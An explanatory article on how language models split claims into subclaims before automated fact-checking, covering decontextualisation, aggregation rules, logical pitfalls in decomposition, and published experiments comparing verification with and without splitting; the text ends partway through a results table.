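# Splitting Claims with Language Models Before Fact-Checking: Effects on Accuracy, and Errors from Added Context and Paraphrase

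## How a claim is split, rewritten and checked

Automated fact-checking uses software to judge whether evidence supports a statement. Since 2023, many such systems have relied on large language models, programs that are trained on huge amounts of text and write new text in response to an instruction (a prompt). These systems check statements from politicians, encyclopedias and, increasingly, language models themselves, whose answers can mix correct facts with invented ones.

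A sentence often asserts several things, some true and some false. Many systems therefore have a language model split it into smaller statements, look for evidence on each, judge each and combine the results. In *Decomposition Dilemmas*, Hu, Long and Wang (2024) call these stages decompose, retrieve, verify and aggregate, and find that splitting does not always improve the final verdict.

*Decomposition* means splitting the original statement, called the *claim*, into smaller statements called *subclaims*, which papers also call "atomic facts" or "atomic claims". The *decomposer* does the splitting and is usually a model together with its prompt. The *verifier* is the model that judges whether evidence supports a claim or subclaim.

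### One sentence through the pipeline

*DNDSCORE* (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, 2024) uses biographies written by language models. One example is a sentence about the actor Liam Neeson that begins "He first gained recognition in the mid-1990s for his starring role" and ends with the names of the film, *Schindler's List*, and its director, Steven Spielberg.

GPT-3.5 split the sentence into six subclaims. One of them, "He gained recognition in the mid-1990s", does not identify who "he" is, so a second model, GPT-4o mini, rewrote each subclaim using the surrounding text. Rewriting a statement so that it keeps its original meaning when read alone is called *decontextualisation*.

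The published example stops there. Suppose the system then searches with each rewritten subclaim, and the best passage it finds says that the Northern Irish actor Liam Neeson won wide recognition for the lead role in Spielberg's 1993 film *Schindler's List*. The last column shows how a strict verifier might judge each subclaim.

| Subclaim after the split | What the rewriting changed | Supposed ruling |
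|---|---|---|
| He gained recognition in the mid-1990s. | "He" became "Liam Neeson, the actor from Northern Ireland" | Unsupported |
| He gained recognition for his starring role. | The same replacement, plus the title of the film | Supported |
| His starring role was in the film Schindler's List. | "His" became "Liam Neeson's" | Supported |
| Schindler's List is a film. | Added that Steven Spielberg directed it | Supported |
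| Steven Spielberg directed Schindler's List. | Nothing | Supported |
| He gained recognition for his role in Schindler's List in the mid-1990s. | "He" became "Liam Neeson" | Unsupported |

In most systems, the verifier checks whether a text *entails* a statement, meaning that the statement must be true whenever the text is true. The hypothetical passage entails that Neeson's starring role was in *Schindler's List*. If 1993 is too early to count as the mid-1990s, the passage does not entail that the recognition came then, though a lenient verifier might accept the date.

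The split is imperfect. *Coverage* is how much of the claim's checkable content the subclaims capture, and all six omit the word "first". A human checker might well have questioned that word, since Neeson had already played the title role in *Darkman* in 1990. *Atomicity* is how finely the claim is split, and a fully atomic subclaim, such as "Schindler's List is a film", states a single fact. The last row of the table is not atomic because it joins the recognition, the role and the date. It also repeats the date from the first row, so one doubtful detail produces two rejections.

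The rewritten column comes from a method that Gunjal and Durrett (2024) introduced in *Molecular Facts*. They argue that replacing a pronoun with a name may not be enough to identify the subject, because a name like George Town fits both a city in the Cayman Islands and one in Malaysia. Their first prompt asks a model to name the main subject of the subclaim and say whether it knows of several people or things with that name. If it does, the model picks a distinguishing detail, such as a profession or a birth year, and a second prompt is used to add that detail to the subclaim.

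But the evidence must now confirm the added detail too. If the retrieved passage had not mentioned Northern Ireland, a strict verifier could have rejected a correct subclaim. Gunjal and Durrett therefore ask for *minimality*, which means adding no more context to a subclaim than its meaning requires. They formally define the best rewriting as the one that the most documents would fully support, among those that make the meaning unambiguous. For example, "Swedish footballer" is enough to identify Ann Jansson, and adding her date of birth would exclude every correct document that omits the date.

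### Verdicts and scores

To give one verdict on the sentence about Neeson, a system needs an *aggregation rule* for combining the six results. If the rule requires every subclaim to be supported, the sentence fails because of its date. *WiCE* (Kamoi, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), a dataset of Wikipedia sentences paired with the web pages they cite, allows three outcomes. A claim is supported if all its subclaims are supported, not supported if all are labelled not supported, and partially supported otherwise. The Neeson sentence would be partially supported.

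Many verifiers return a score between 0 and 1 instead of a label. The simplest strict rule takes the lowest score, but then a single mistake by the verifier can decide the outcome. Kamoi and colleagues preferred the harmonic mean, which is more sensitive to low scores than an ordinary average, and Hu and colleagues adopted it with a threshold of 0.5. If the four supported subclaims score 0.9 each and the two with the date score 0.2 each, the harmonic mean is 6 ÷ (4/0.9 + 2/0.2), or about 0.42, and the claim fails. If only one subclaim contained the date and scored 0.2, and the other five scored 0.9, the mean would be about 0.57 and the claim would pass despite the same doubtful date.

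Researchers grade such verdicts against human labels. If 80% of the claims in a test are supported, a system that always answers "supported" is right 80% of the time. Many studies therefore report *balanced accuracy*, the average of the accuracy on supported claims and the accuracy on unsupported claims. This system's balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as random guessing between two classes. Another common measure is *F1*, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the items a system selects that are correct) and recall (the share of all correct items that it selects). *Macro F1* is the average of the F1 scores for each class.

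The other use of the procedure is to score a long text, where nobody needs a yes or no on the whole. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, asked language models for biographies and computed, for each one,

FActScore = subclaims that the reference source supports ÷ all subclaims in the text.

The Neeson sentence would score four out of six, or 67%. A model's overall score is the average over the biographies it agreed to write. When people checked the claims against Wikipedia, InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and the search-based PerplexityAI 71.5%. All three systems date from early 2023 and are far behind today's models.

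The formula gives every subclaim equal weight, so "Schindler's List is a film" counts as much as the disputed date. It also ignores recall, so a model can raise its score by writing less. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) corrects for this with a measure taken from an earlier method. It sets a target K, the median number of subclaims in the answers that different models give to the same kind of question. Precision is the share of an answer's subclaims that the evidence supports. Recall is the number of supported subclaims divided by K, capped at 1. An answer with 15 supported subclaims out of 20, where K is 30, has a precision of 0.75, a recall of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.6.

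A verifier's error can matter much more for a single verdict than for a score. A ChatGPT biography in Min and colleagues' data contained about 35 subclaims, so wrongly rejecting one lowers the biography's score by about three percentage points. If a single verdict required all 35 to be supported, wrongly rejecting one could reverse that verdict.

### Reasons for splitting, and the places where a model writes new text

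The literature gives three reasons for splitting claims. First, a search on a single assertion can return evidence that a search on a sentence with several assertions may miss. Second, the parts should be easier to judge. Kamoi and colleagues expected entailment models to do better on short, simple statements than on long ones. Third, a system that judges the parts separately can locate the error. This was an important reason for Min and colleagues, who found that 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. Giving such a sentence a single label means either rejecting its true parts along with the rest or using "partly supported", a category on which human annotators may not agree.

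These benefits depend on subclaims that faithfully restate the claim. In decomposition and decontextualisation, a language model writes new sentences, and the verifier judges those instead of the original claim. The other steps don't rewrite the claim, because retrieval fetches existing text, the verifier returns a label or a number, and aggregation is arithmetic. Some systems also have a model write the search queries. A bad query can make the system miss evidence, but it doesn't change the statement being checked.

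Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, stress that a model which writes freely produces fluent subclaims, but these may assert more than the original claim. They illustrate this with a deliberately false sentence that calls Charles Babbage a French mathematician, philosopher and food critic. A faulty decomposition adds that he was an engineer and a dancer. The Neeson example contains milder additions, which are reasonable but absent from the original sentence. When Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze had one model split and rewrite the sentence in a single step, it added a subclaim explaining that "the mid-1990s" refers to the years around 1995. When they rewrote the whole sentence before splitting it, the model added that Neeson's recognition came after the film's release.

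Even when nothing is added, people and models disagree about where to split a claim. Min and colleagues asked human annotators to correct subclaims that InstructGPT had written. The annotators split them further in 18% of cases and merged them in 34%.

### Four designs from 2023 and 2024

Checking a text in pieces is older than these models. Kamoi and colleagues trace it to work on evaluating summaries, in particular the Pyramid method of 2004, which breaks a summary into units of content to see how much of the important material it covers. To check whether a summary agreed with its source, some later researchers tested entailment for single grammatical links between words, while others turned the summary into pairs of questions and answers. Kamoi and colleagues found these units too fine for their human annotators to label, and in 2023 they used a language model to do the splitting.

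The WiCE paper's method, Claim-Split, gives GPT-3.5 the instruction "Segment the following sentence into individual facts" and six worked examples, chosen so that the subclaims in each cover the whole input. Claim-Split does not rewrite the subclaims, so pronouns stay as they are. This did little harm in WiCE, because the evidence is the page that Wikipedia cites, which almost always concerns the right person or event.

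FActScore followed within months. Its prompt asks InstructGPT to break a sentence into "independent facts", and its worked examples split sentences into very small pieces: a sentence about a producer who has worked with Willie Nelson yields, among others, "He is successful" and "Willie Nelson is an artist". The system then retrieves passages and asks a model whether each subclaim is true or false. FActScore also leaves "he" in place, but this is less of a problem than in an open web search because it retrieves passages only from the Wikipedia page of the person in question. Later work showed that the scores depend on the decomposer.

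Jerry Wei and colleagues introduced SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, in 2024. It moved the checking to Google Search, where vague references matter more. According to Song and colleagues, who offer a competing method, SAFE prepares subclaims in three steps. It splits the text with FActScore's prompt and a short task description, revises vague references, and drops subclaims that seem irrelevant to the question. When Song and colleagues ran these steps on five texts, the relevance check removed 11% of 211 subclaims, but 58% of the removed ones were relevant.

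VeriScore, Song and colleagues' own method, prompts a model to extract only facts that outside sources could confirm or refute, and to skip opinions, advice, hypotheticals and personal stories. Each subclaim should describe one event or state, together with the times, places and other modifiers that identify it. VeriScore does not aim for full atomicity because some statements lose their meaning when split; Song and colleagues give the example of a sentence about the precedent set by Andrew Johnson's impeachment. The model receives one marked sentence at a time, with up to three sentences before it and one after, and resolves pronouns as it extracts. Three human raters compared the output with SAFE's and preferred VeriScore's in 334 of 360 judgements. The raters were instructed to favour verifiable content, so the result mainly confirms that the prompt works as intended.

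Multi-step checking is slow. Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues (2025) report in *VeriFastScore* that methods like FActScore and VeriScore take 100 seconds or more for a single answer, and they trained one model to extract and verify claims together. Multi-step checking is still in use, however. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses VeriScore as its main measure, with GPT-5 as the underlying model.

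### A five-step prompt in 2026

An evaluation of fact-checkers from October 2026 goes further in rewriting. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, took 85 questions about misleading information that had circulated on Japanese social media, and collected two answers to each from a pool of eleven language models. To split the answers they used a prompt from Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VeriFact*, a system built to repair incomplete subclaims. The model works through five steps:

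1. It splits each sentence into atomic subclaims.
2. It resolves unclear references, such as pronouns and incomplete names.
3. It restores relations of time, cause and comparison that the split has cut off. In an example from Liu and colleagues, "Taking the train or the bus would be a longer journey" gains the words "compared to flying".
4. It adds other context, such as presuppositions.
5. It checks whether each subclaim is concrete and objectively verifiable, and revises it if necessary.

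Niwa and colleagues used another prompt to turn each finished subclaim into a search query. They kept up to ten pages per subclaim, all from a list of 1,397 approved web domains. Three annotators then labelled each subclaim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. One answer stated that there is normally a fee for calling an ambulance in Japan, which was refuted by a page describing the service as free. Niwa and colleagues then used the labelled subclaims to test six models as verifiers, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.

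The annotators also had a label for statements that no evidence could settle, such as value judgements or a chatbot's remarks about its own limits. They gave it to 175 of the 1,913 subclaims in the final dataset (9.1%), although the fifth step is meant to catch such statements. Niwa and colleagues had already discarded another 20 subclaims as malformed or impossible to interpret. The decomposer was Llama-3-8B, a small model from 2024, and a current model might well leave fewer of these problems.

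## What splitting can gain and lose in theory

After splitting a claim, a system usually judges only the subclaims and infers the verdict on the claim from them. This inference is sound when the claim entails each subclaim and the subclaims together entail the claim. Kamoi and colleagues call these conditions correctness and completeness, but define them by the information in the subclaims rather than by strict entailment.

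If both conditions hold, evidence that entails the claim also entails every subclaim, because each subclaim follows from the claim. Evidence that entails every subclaim also entails the claim, because the claim follows from the subclaims together. Splitting therefore wouldn't change the verdict if the verifier made no mistakes and the claim counted as supported exactly when every subclaim was. *CREDENCE* (2026) gives an example that meets both conditions. The sentence reports that a prime minister announced a $50 billion stimulus and that unemployment fell to 3.8%, and it splits cleanly at "and".

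Suppose the decomposer adds that the prime minister made the announcement in parliament. The original sentence does not entail this, so if the announcement came at a press conference, the system rejects a true claim. Or suppose the decomposer drops the figure and writes only that unemployment fell. If the rate fell to 4.1%, both subclaims are true and the system accepts a false claim. Additions therefore tend to make the system reject true claims, while omissions tend to make it accept false ones. Neither error is certain, since the added or omitted detail may be true. A decomposer that changes a detail, such as writing 4.1% instead of 3.8%, breaks both conditions and can cause either error.

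The conditions guarantee less when a system must also distinguish refuted claims from unproven ones. Srikanth and Rudinger (2025), in *NLI under the Microscope*, assume that a text which contradicts a statement will contradict at least one of its parts, but there are exceptions. For example, evidence that a runner won only one of the 100 metres and the 200 metres contradicts the claim that she won both. The evidence doesn't show which race she won, so a system that checks the races separately would report a lack of evidence instead of a refutation.

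### Claims that are more than lists of facts

Many claims assert a relation between their parts, or do not assert the parts themselves. The table shows a careless split for each of six common types of such claims.

| Type | Claim | Careless split | Possible wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | She resigned because of the scandal. | She resigned. There was a scandal. | Accepts the claim when she left for her health |
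| Comparison | Prices rose faster in Spain than in Italy. | Prices rose in Spain. Prices rose in Italy. | Accepts the claim when Italian prices rose faster |
| Attribution | The minister said the vaccine is unsafe. | The minister discussed the vaccine. The vaccine is unsafe. | Rejects an accurate report of a false statement |
| Conditional | If the dam fails, the town will flood. | The dam will fail. The town will flood. | Rejects a true warning because the dam is sound |
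| Negation | The firm did not both cut jobs and raise prices. | The firm did not cut jobs. The firm did not raise prices. | Rejects the claim when the firm did only one of them |
| Quantifier | Every minister backed the bill. | Minister A backed the bill. Minister B backed the bill. | Accepts the claim when minister C opposed the bill |

A decomposer can preserve a cause by keeping it in a subclaim. Hu and colleagues give the example of a claim that France cancelled the visas of 183 Pakistani citizens and deported 118 because of Imran Khan's criticism of Emmanuel Macron. A faulty split lists the cancellations and the deportations without the reason, and the corrected version repeats the reason in both subclaims. This works because the claim names two effects, whereas the resignation claim names only one, so a subclaim that kept its cause would be the original claim. Including that subclaim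 would make the split sound again, but the verifier would have to check the original claim plus two easier ones.

The order of events can imply a cause even when no word states it. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, had GPT-4o mini retell 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes with the events in the wrong order. In their example, a man's violence leads to a break-up. The false version moves it after the woman's outing with another man, which shifts the blame to her. Every event is real, so a verifier that checks them one at a time has little to reject. Zheng and colleagues measured how often a method scored the true version above the reordered one, where chance is 50%. FActScore, running on GPT-4o mini, did so 50.5% of the time, and the same model reading whole texts did so 64.2% of the time. A current model would probably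 do better on whole texts, but even a perfect verifier could not detect the change from subclaims that leave out the order.

More than a century ago, Bertrand Russell identified the difficulty with splitting comparisons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Russell's Logical Atomism* illustrates it with the claim "Shaquille O'Neal is taller than Michael Jordan." Replacing the claim with their heights, 7 feet 2 inches and 6 feet 6 inches, leaves out the fact that the first height exceeds the second, which is another comparison. A fact-checking system can get that fact from arithmetic. But the original claim doesn't entail either height, so a source that lists Jordan as half an inch shorter could lead the system to reject a true claim.

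Attribution needs similar care, since a report of an opinion can be true when the opinion is false. Russell (1918) observed in *The Philosophy of Logical Atomism* that a belief is a fact whether it is true or false. *TriQua* (2026) accordingly prompts the decomposer to treat the existence of an opinion as the fact to check. But its example turns "Critics described the movie as thrilling" into "Critics expressed a positive view". That would also be true if the critics had called the film charming, so the split avoids an unfair rejection but loses a checkable detail.

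A claim containing "or" may be properly split but judged by the wrong rule for combining the verdicts on its parts. In Russell's logic, the truth of a sentence built with "and" or "or" depends only on the truth of its parts, but a rule that requires support for every part works only for "and". "The minister resigned or retired" needs support for only one part. Ordinary conditionals are harder because they can be supported even when both parts are false. For example, an engineer can establish that a dam's failure would flood a town while the dam is standing and the town is dry.

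According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Russell concluded by 1918 that a list of individual cases cannot by itself establish a statement about "all", because one must also know that there are no other cases. The table's last example is missing the subclaim that A and B are the only ministers. For a large group, the completeness of the list may be the hardest part to verify.

Splitting a claim about a group can also cause the opposite error. North America, Europe and Asia together surround the Arctic Ocean. Hu and colleagues show a split of this claim in which the ocean is "surrounded by" each continent separately, which turns one true claim into three false ones.

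### Combining the results

Even after a sound split, the verifier makes mistakes, and the aggregation rule determines how much each mistake affects the final verdict. Suppose four subclaims score 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.30, and the claim passes if their combined score is above 0.5.

| Rule | Combined score | Verdict | Fourth score needed to fail the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.30 | Not supported | 0.50 or lower |
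| Harmonic mean | 0.62 | Supported | About 0.21 or lower |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.79 | Supported | None: even a score of 0 leaves 0.71 |

The harmonic mean here is 4 ÷ (3/0.95 + 1/0.30). Requiring every subclaim to score above 0.5 gives the same verdicts as taking the minimum.

As the list of subclaims grows, a single low score lowers the harmonic mean less, so a decomposer can change the verdict just by adding true, trivial subclaims. With nine subclaims at 0.95, the claim fails only if a tenth scores about 0.10 or lower. This helps when the low score is the verifier's mistake, but it can let a claim pass when the subclaim really is false.

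The strict rule instead tends to reject true claims that have many parts. If the verifier accepts each true subclaim 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, the rule accepts a true four-part claim about 81% of the time (0.95⁴) and a true ten-part claim about 60% of the time. But it also accepts few false claims. If the verifier wrongly accepts a false subclaim 10% of the time, the rule accepts a four-part claim with one false part about 9% of the time (0.95³ × 0.10).

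However, errors are often not independent. The same verifier judges every subclaim and may repeatedly misread the same kind of sentence. Several subclaims may depend on one unreliable web page, or on one search that returned results about the wrong person. Some subclaims also overlap, like the two that repeated the date in the Neeson example.

Shared errors make the strict rule less likely to reject a true claim. A verifier that always erred on all four parts or on none would accept the claim 95% of the time. But shared errors can also make a false claim more likely to be accepted. If two of the four parts are false, a verifier with independent errors accepts the claim in about 0.9% of cases, while one that always accepts both false parts or neither accepts it in about 9%.

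Srikanth and Rudinger found that combining separate judgements can lower accuracy even when a system does no searching. They used 1,000 examples from SNLI, a dataset in which a model decides whether an image caption entails a second sentence, contradicts it or does neither. Llama-3-8B split the second sentences, and six models judged both the whole sentences and the parts. Each model first discarded any part that it classified as not entailed by the whole sentence. All six models were less accurate when their verdicts were built from the parts. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 88.5% to 81.9%, and Llama-3-70B's fell from 87.7% to 84.8%. The sentences are short, so splitting had little complexity to remove, and all six models are from 2024 or earlier. Srikanth and Rudinger suggest that the parts may sometimes be harder to judge than the whole.

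### A formula for the trade-off

Hu and colleagues proposed a simple model of when splitting pays. It uses these quantities:

- *k* is the complexity of a statement, which they approximate by its length or the number of assertions in it. The original claim has complexity *k_o*, and its subclaims have a lower average complexity, *k_d*.
- *A(k)* is the verifier's accuracy on statements of complexity *k*.
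- *e_r* is the probability that one search goes wrong, for example by returning irrelevant or misleading text.
- *E_r* is the accumulated retrieval error over the searches for all the subclaims.
- *E_d* is the error that the decomposition introduces.

Without splitting, a correct verdict requires one successful search and a correct judgement. With splitting, it requires a faithful decomposition, successful searches for all the subclaims and correct judgement of the simpler statements. Treating these steps as independent, one can multiply their probabilities:

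Accuracy without splitting = A(k_o) × (1 − e_r)

Accuracy with splitting = A(k_d) × (1 − E_d) × (1 − E_r)

Splitting helps when the second product is larger than the first. Simpler statements are easier to verify, so A(k_d) should exceed A(k_o). An error analysis in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found that when the decomposer left complex statements whole, the verifier tended to accept them on evidence for only some of their parts. But splitting also gives the system more opportunities to make errors.

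As an illustration, let e_r and E_d both be 0.05, and suppose the system checks three subclaims with independent retrieval errors. The chance that at least one search fails is E_r = 1 − 0.95³, or about 0.14. If splitting raises a weak verifier's accuracy from 0.55 to 0.85, the system scores 0.55 × 0.95 = 0.52 without splitting and 0.85 × 0.95 × 0.86 = 0.69 with it. A strong verifier has less to gain. If its accuracy rises only from 0.85 to 0.90, the system's score falls from 0.81 to 0.73. To break even, the strong verifier would need an accuracy of about 0.99 on the subclaims.

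The system's accuracy also depends on the number of subclaims. If the weak verifier stays at 0.85 but has nine subclaims to check, the system's accuracy falls to 0.51, slightly below the 0.52 it had without splitting. Hu and colleagues tested the predicted pattern on inputs of different lengths, but they did not measure E_d or E_r. The formula can explain why splitting might help one system and harm another, but predicting the result for a new system requires estimating those terms.

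It also includes A(k_d) only once, although the verifier judges every subclaim, and this simplification could change the answer. If the verifier's accuracy is 0.90 on each of three true subclaims and its errors are independent, the strict rule accepts the claim only 73% of the time, even with no retrieval or decomposition errors. The 0.90 in the example must therefore be the accuracy after the subclaim verdicts are combined, which is harder to achieve.

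Another simplification makes splitting look worse than it may be: the formula uses the same error rate for a search on the whole claim and a search on one subclaim, although better retrieval is one of the main reasons to split. Suppose a search on the whole claim fails 20% of the time and a search on a subclaim fails 5% of the time. The strong verifier's system then scores 0.68 without splitting and 0.73 with it, so splitting helps after all. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) likewise finds that the benefit depends on evidence matched to each subclaim and on reliable subclaim labels.

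Finally, the formula treats every decomposition error as fatal. Human checks give a rough idea of how common such errors are. Kamoi and colleagues found an incorrect subclaim or missing information in 8.6% of the claims that GPT-3.5 split. In *VetScore* (2026), a study of answers to veterinary questions, a manual check found faults in 11 of 120 splits (9%). Correcting those 11 and rerunning the system changed the score by an average of 0.07 for the affected passages and 0.006 across all 120. Most of the faults were minor, so an error count would overstate E_d here. A strict verdict could be more sensitive to such faults than this score was.

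### Where splitting should stop

If extra subclaims bring extra errors, a decomposer needs a stopping point, and the two entailment conditions don't provide one. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, give the example "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban". This claim divides naturally into one subclaim about each state. But a decomposer could also write that some state has banned plastic bags, that California has a ban of some kind, and even that California exists.

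The original claim entails all of these. Adding them to the two natural subclaims contributes no information and gives the verifier three more chances to err. If they replaced the natural subclaims, no subclaim would mention New York. Any claim entails infinitely many weaker statements, so "split as far as possible" is not a usable instruction, and Metropolitansky and Larson leave atomicity out of their criteria for judging decomposers.

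Russell's *logical atomism* offers a possible limit to splitting. Its simplest facts, called atomic facts, consist of one thing having a quality or several things standing in a relation. Wanner and colleagues adapted the idea for a decomposer in which each subclaim gives one property of a person, thing or event in the sentence, or one relation between two of them. They do not count existence as a property, which rules out the subclaim that California exists. The subclaim that some state has banned plastic bags is not atomic in Russell's sense either, because it names no particular state.

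The treatment of events comes from *neo-Davidsonian semantics*, which develops an idea of the philosopher Donald Davidson. Williams (2020), in *Events in semantics*, explains it with the sentence "Jo yelled 'Yo' loudly". In slightly simplified notation, its meaning is:

∃e [Yelling(e) ∧ Agent(e, Jo) ∧ Content(e, "Yo") ∧ Loud(e)]

In words, there was an event *e* that was a yelling, Jo did it, "Yo" was what Jo yelled, and it was loud. This explains why "Jo yelled" follows from the longer sentence, since if several conditions hold of an event, any smaller set of them holds too. It also suggests that splitting should stop once each condition has its own subclaim.

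The theory guarantees only that the claim entails the subclaims. In the formula, all the conditions apply to the same event *e*, but separate sentences can fail to specify that they describe the same event. *Adverbs of action and logical form* gives the example of a man who cut a roast with a knife, at midnight, in the kitchen. The shorter versions of this sentence do not together entail the full one, because he might have cut the roast with a knife at noon and with scissors at midnight. Adding that he cut it only once would rule this out, but the original sentence doesn't entail that.

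Splitting can also turn a false political claim into true subclaims. "The senator met the lobbyist in Paris in 2019" can be split into "The senator met the lobbyist in Paris" and "The senator met the lobbyist in 2019." If their only meetings were in Paris in 2017 and in Washington in 2019, both subclaims are true but the original claim is false. Finer splitting makes such mismatches more likely unless each subclaim identifies which event it describes.

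Dropping words is not always valid, even in the safe direction. "He did not cut the roast with a knife" does not entail "He did not cut the roast", and a former president is not a president. Williams warns that event semantics itself allows some unsound inferences under the ordinary idea of an event.

Mechanical splitting also produces nonsense. In *CLATTER* (2025), a prompt modelled on Davidson's ideas splits a caption about a blue motorcycle parked by "paint chipped doors" into parts that include "the doors are paint". The method rejects a claim if the evidence does not support every part, so a verifier that reads this part literally would reject an accurate caption. Wanner and colleagues found that a grammatical parser similarly turned "civil rights" into "Rights are civil".

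Russell conceded in 1918 that analysis might go on forever, and later argued that it was enough to treat something as simple until one had reason to think it complex. Practical prompts take a similar approach, with the purpose determining where splitting stops. *PACE* (2026), which stores facts in a knowledge base to find conflicts in users' requests, defines "atomic" as one indivisible unit of knowledge, not the shortest possible fragment. Its prompt keeps closely connected details of a single event together and splits only where the parts could be stored or retrieved independently. By that rule, the senator's meeting would stay in the same claim as its place and date.

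## Tests that compare checking with and without splitting

The direct way to measure the effect of splitting is to run the same verifier on whole claims and then on their subclaims, and compare both sets of verdicts with human labels. The difference in accuracy is the net effect of splitting for that combination of verifier, decomposer, evidence source and aggregation rule, but it doesn't show which of them was responsible. Since 2023, such tests have found gains, losses and no change.

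### Results from 2023 and 2024

Kamoi and colleagues tested two entailment models built on T5, a language model that is older and much smaller than those behind chatbots. One had about 770 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and the other had 3 billion. They had each model score either the whole claim or its subclaims, and they combined the subclaim scores by taking their harmonic mean.

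The measure was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen supported claim scores higher than a randomly chosen unsupported one. Guessing gives 50%. AUROC doesn't depend on the score at which a system starts accepting claims.

| Dataset | Smaller T5, whole → split | Larger T5, whole → split |
|---|---|---|
| WiCE | 79.2 → 83.3 | 80.2 → 83.2 |
| VitaminC (fact-checking, 500 longest claims) | 80.2 → 87.2 | 90.6 → 92.8 |
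| PAWS (paraphrases, 500 longest) | 83.7 → 86.1 | 89.5 → 88.8 |
| FRANK (one-sentence news summaries) | 86.7 → 89.7 | 93.2 → 93.7 |

Splitting raised seven of the eight scores, and four of the gains were statistically significant. The smaller model gained more on every dataset. Better training also reduced the benefit. Splitting raised the larger model's score on WiCE from 82.0 to 88.0 when it had trained only on WiCE, but only from 88.2 to 89.7 when it had also trained on a general entailment dataset.

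The design of WiCE favours splitting, because Kamoi and colleagues dropped every claim that GPT-3.5 left whole or broke into more than six parts, and they derived each claim's label from the labels of its subclaims. But the labels in the other three datasets don't depend on the split, and the smaller model gained from splitting on all three.

A separate test with GPT-4 shows why judging easier parts may not produce better verdicts on whole claims. Given the relevant evidence sentences, GPT-4 correctly judged 92% of 100 subclaims but only 77% of 100 whole claims. WiCE claims have three subclaims on average. If GPT-4's errors were independent, it would judge all three correctly about 78% of the time (0.92³), close to its 77% accuracy on whole claims.

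In the next comparison, splitting had opposite effects on two models. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *FELM*, collected ChatGPT's answers in five domains and divided them into short segments, mostly single sentences. They asked models which segments contained errors. In the split version, a segment passed only if all its subclaims did. The verifier read all the subclaims from an answer in one list, so it had more context than a verifier that sees them one at a time. The F1 scores below are for finding errors.

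| Help given to the verifier | ChatGPT, whole → split | GPT-4, whole → split |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9 → 11.8 | 35.4 → 33.1 |
| Reasoning before answering | 3.8 → 7.4 | 42.0 → 31.7 |
| Links to sources | 7.4 → 14.1 | 45.0 → 40.4 |
| Text from the sources | 15.7 → 25.5 | 48.3 → 46.0 |

ChatGPT gained mainly by flagging more segments. With text from the sources, it found 20% of the errors instead of 10%, and about a third of its warnings were right with or without that text. Its balanced accuracy rose from 53.1% to 55.9%, still close to chance. ChatGPT was also judging its own answers, and Chen and colleagues suggest that a model has more trouble finding its own errors.

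GPT-4 raised more false alarms after splitting. Without help, it found about a quarter of the errors both with and without splitting, but the share of its warnings that were right fell from 64% to 46% with splitting. One would expect this from the strict rule.

The loss varied by subject, though. With text from the sources, GPT-4's F1 fell from 52.2 to 31.3 on writing and recommendations, but only from 53.6 to 50.4 on world knowledge. Without help, its F1 on science and technology rose from 19.7 to 28.8. The averages in the table understate the effect where splitting took place, because they also include mathematics and reasoning. Chen and colleagues left those two subjects unsplit because the steps depend on one another.

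By 2024, some researchers were training verifiers to handle several facts at once. Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024), in *MiniCheck*, built small models for this purpose and tested whether splitting claims still helped these and other models. Their benchmark has about 13,000 test claims from ten datasets, mostly sentences written by language models, each paired with the documents to check it against. Tang and colleagues split the claims with the WiCE prompt, which usually gave two to four subclaims, and counted a claim as supported only if all its subclaims were.

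Splitting claims barely changed GPT-4's average balanced accuracy, which went from 75.3% to 75.6%, but it raised the cost of the test from $107 to $212. Tang and colleagues estimate that splitting multiplies time and cost by two to four, and advise against it until it brings a clear gain in accuracy. The average changed little because larger gains and losses on individual datasets offset each other. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 67.6% to 73.2% on ClaimVerify, a set of sentences from AI search engines, but fell from 80.4% to 77.6% on WiCE.

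Of the seven specialised verifiers, four gained between 0.1 and 1.2 points and three lost between 1.4 and 3.3. The two weakest, SummaC-CV and QAFactEval, lost the most, so weak verifiers do not always benefit. Some of SummaC-CV's loss may come from a badly placed threshold, since choosing a separate threshold for each dataset raised its score on whole claims from 62.1% to 71.3%.

This benchmark could not test whether splitting claims helps a system search for evidence, because the documents were fixed in advance. Tang and colleagues note that a system may still need to split a claim to find the evidence, even if it doesn't need to split the claim to judge it.

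### Three verifiers on four datasets

Hu and colleagues tried to explain these conflicting results with a larger experiment that included searching. They compared whole claims with subclaims produced by the VeriScore, WiCE and FActScore prompts, all run on GPT-4o-mini. They searched separately for each subclaim and combined the scores using the harmonic mean.

The verifiers were AlignScore, a small entailment model from 2023; a 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck, larger than the versions in the 2024 test; and GPT-4o-mini. All three are far weaker than the leading models of December 2026.

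Two of the datasets contain single claims, 382 from WiCE and 400 political claims from ClaimDecomp. The other two contain whole chatbot answers, 184 from FELM's world-knowledge questions and 396 from Bing Chat, averaging 67 and 352 tokens (words or pieces of words) respectively. Hu and colleagues searched Wikipedia for the WiCE claims and Google for the rest. The table gives balanced accuracy in per cent.

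| Dataset | Verifier | Whole | VeriScore prompt | WiCE prompt | FActScore prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WiCE | AlignScore | 54.8 | 52.2 | 56.3 | 56.9 |
| WiCE | MiniCheck | 80.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 71.1 |
| ClaimDecomp | AlignScore | 51.4 | 53.9 | 55.2 | 56.5 |
| ClaimDecomp | MiniCheck | 59.5 | 59.3 | 59.2 | 56.7 |
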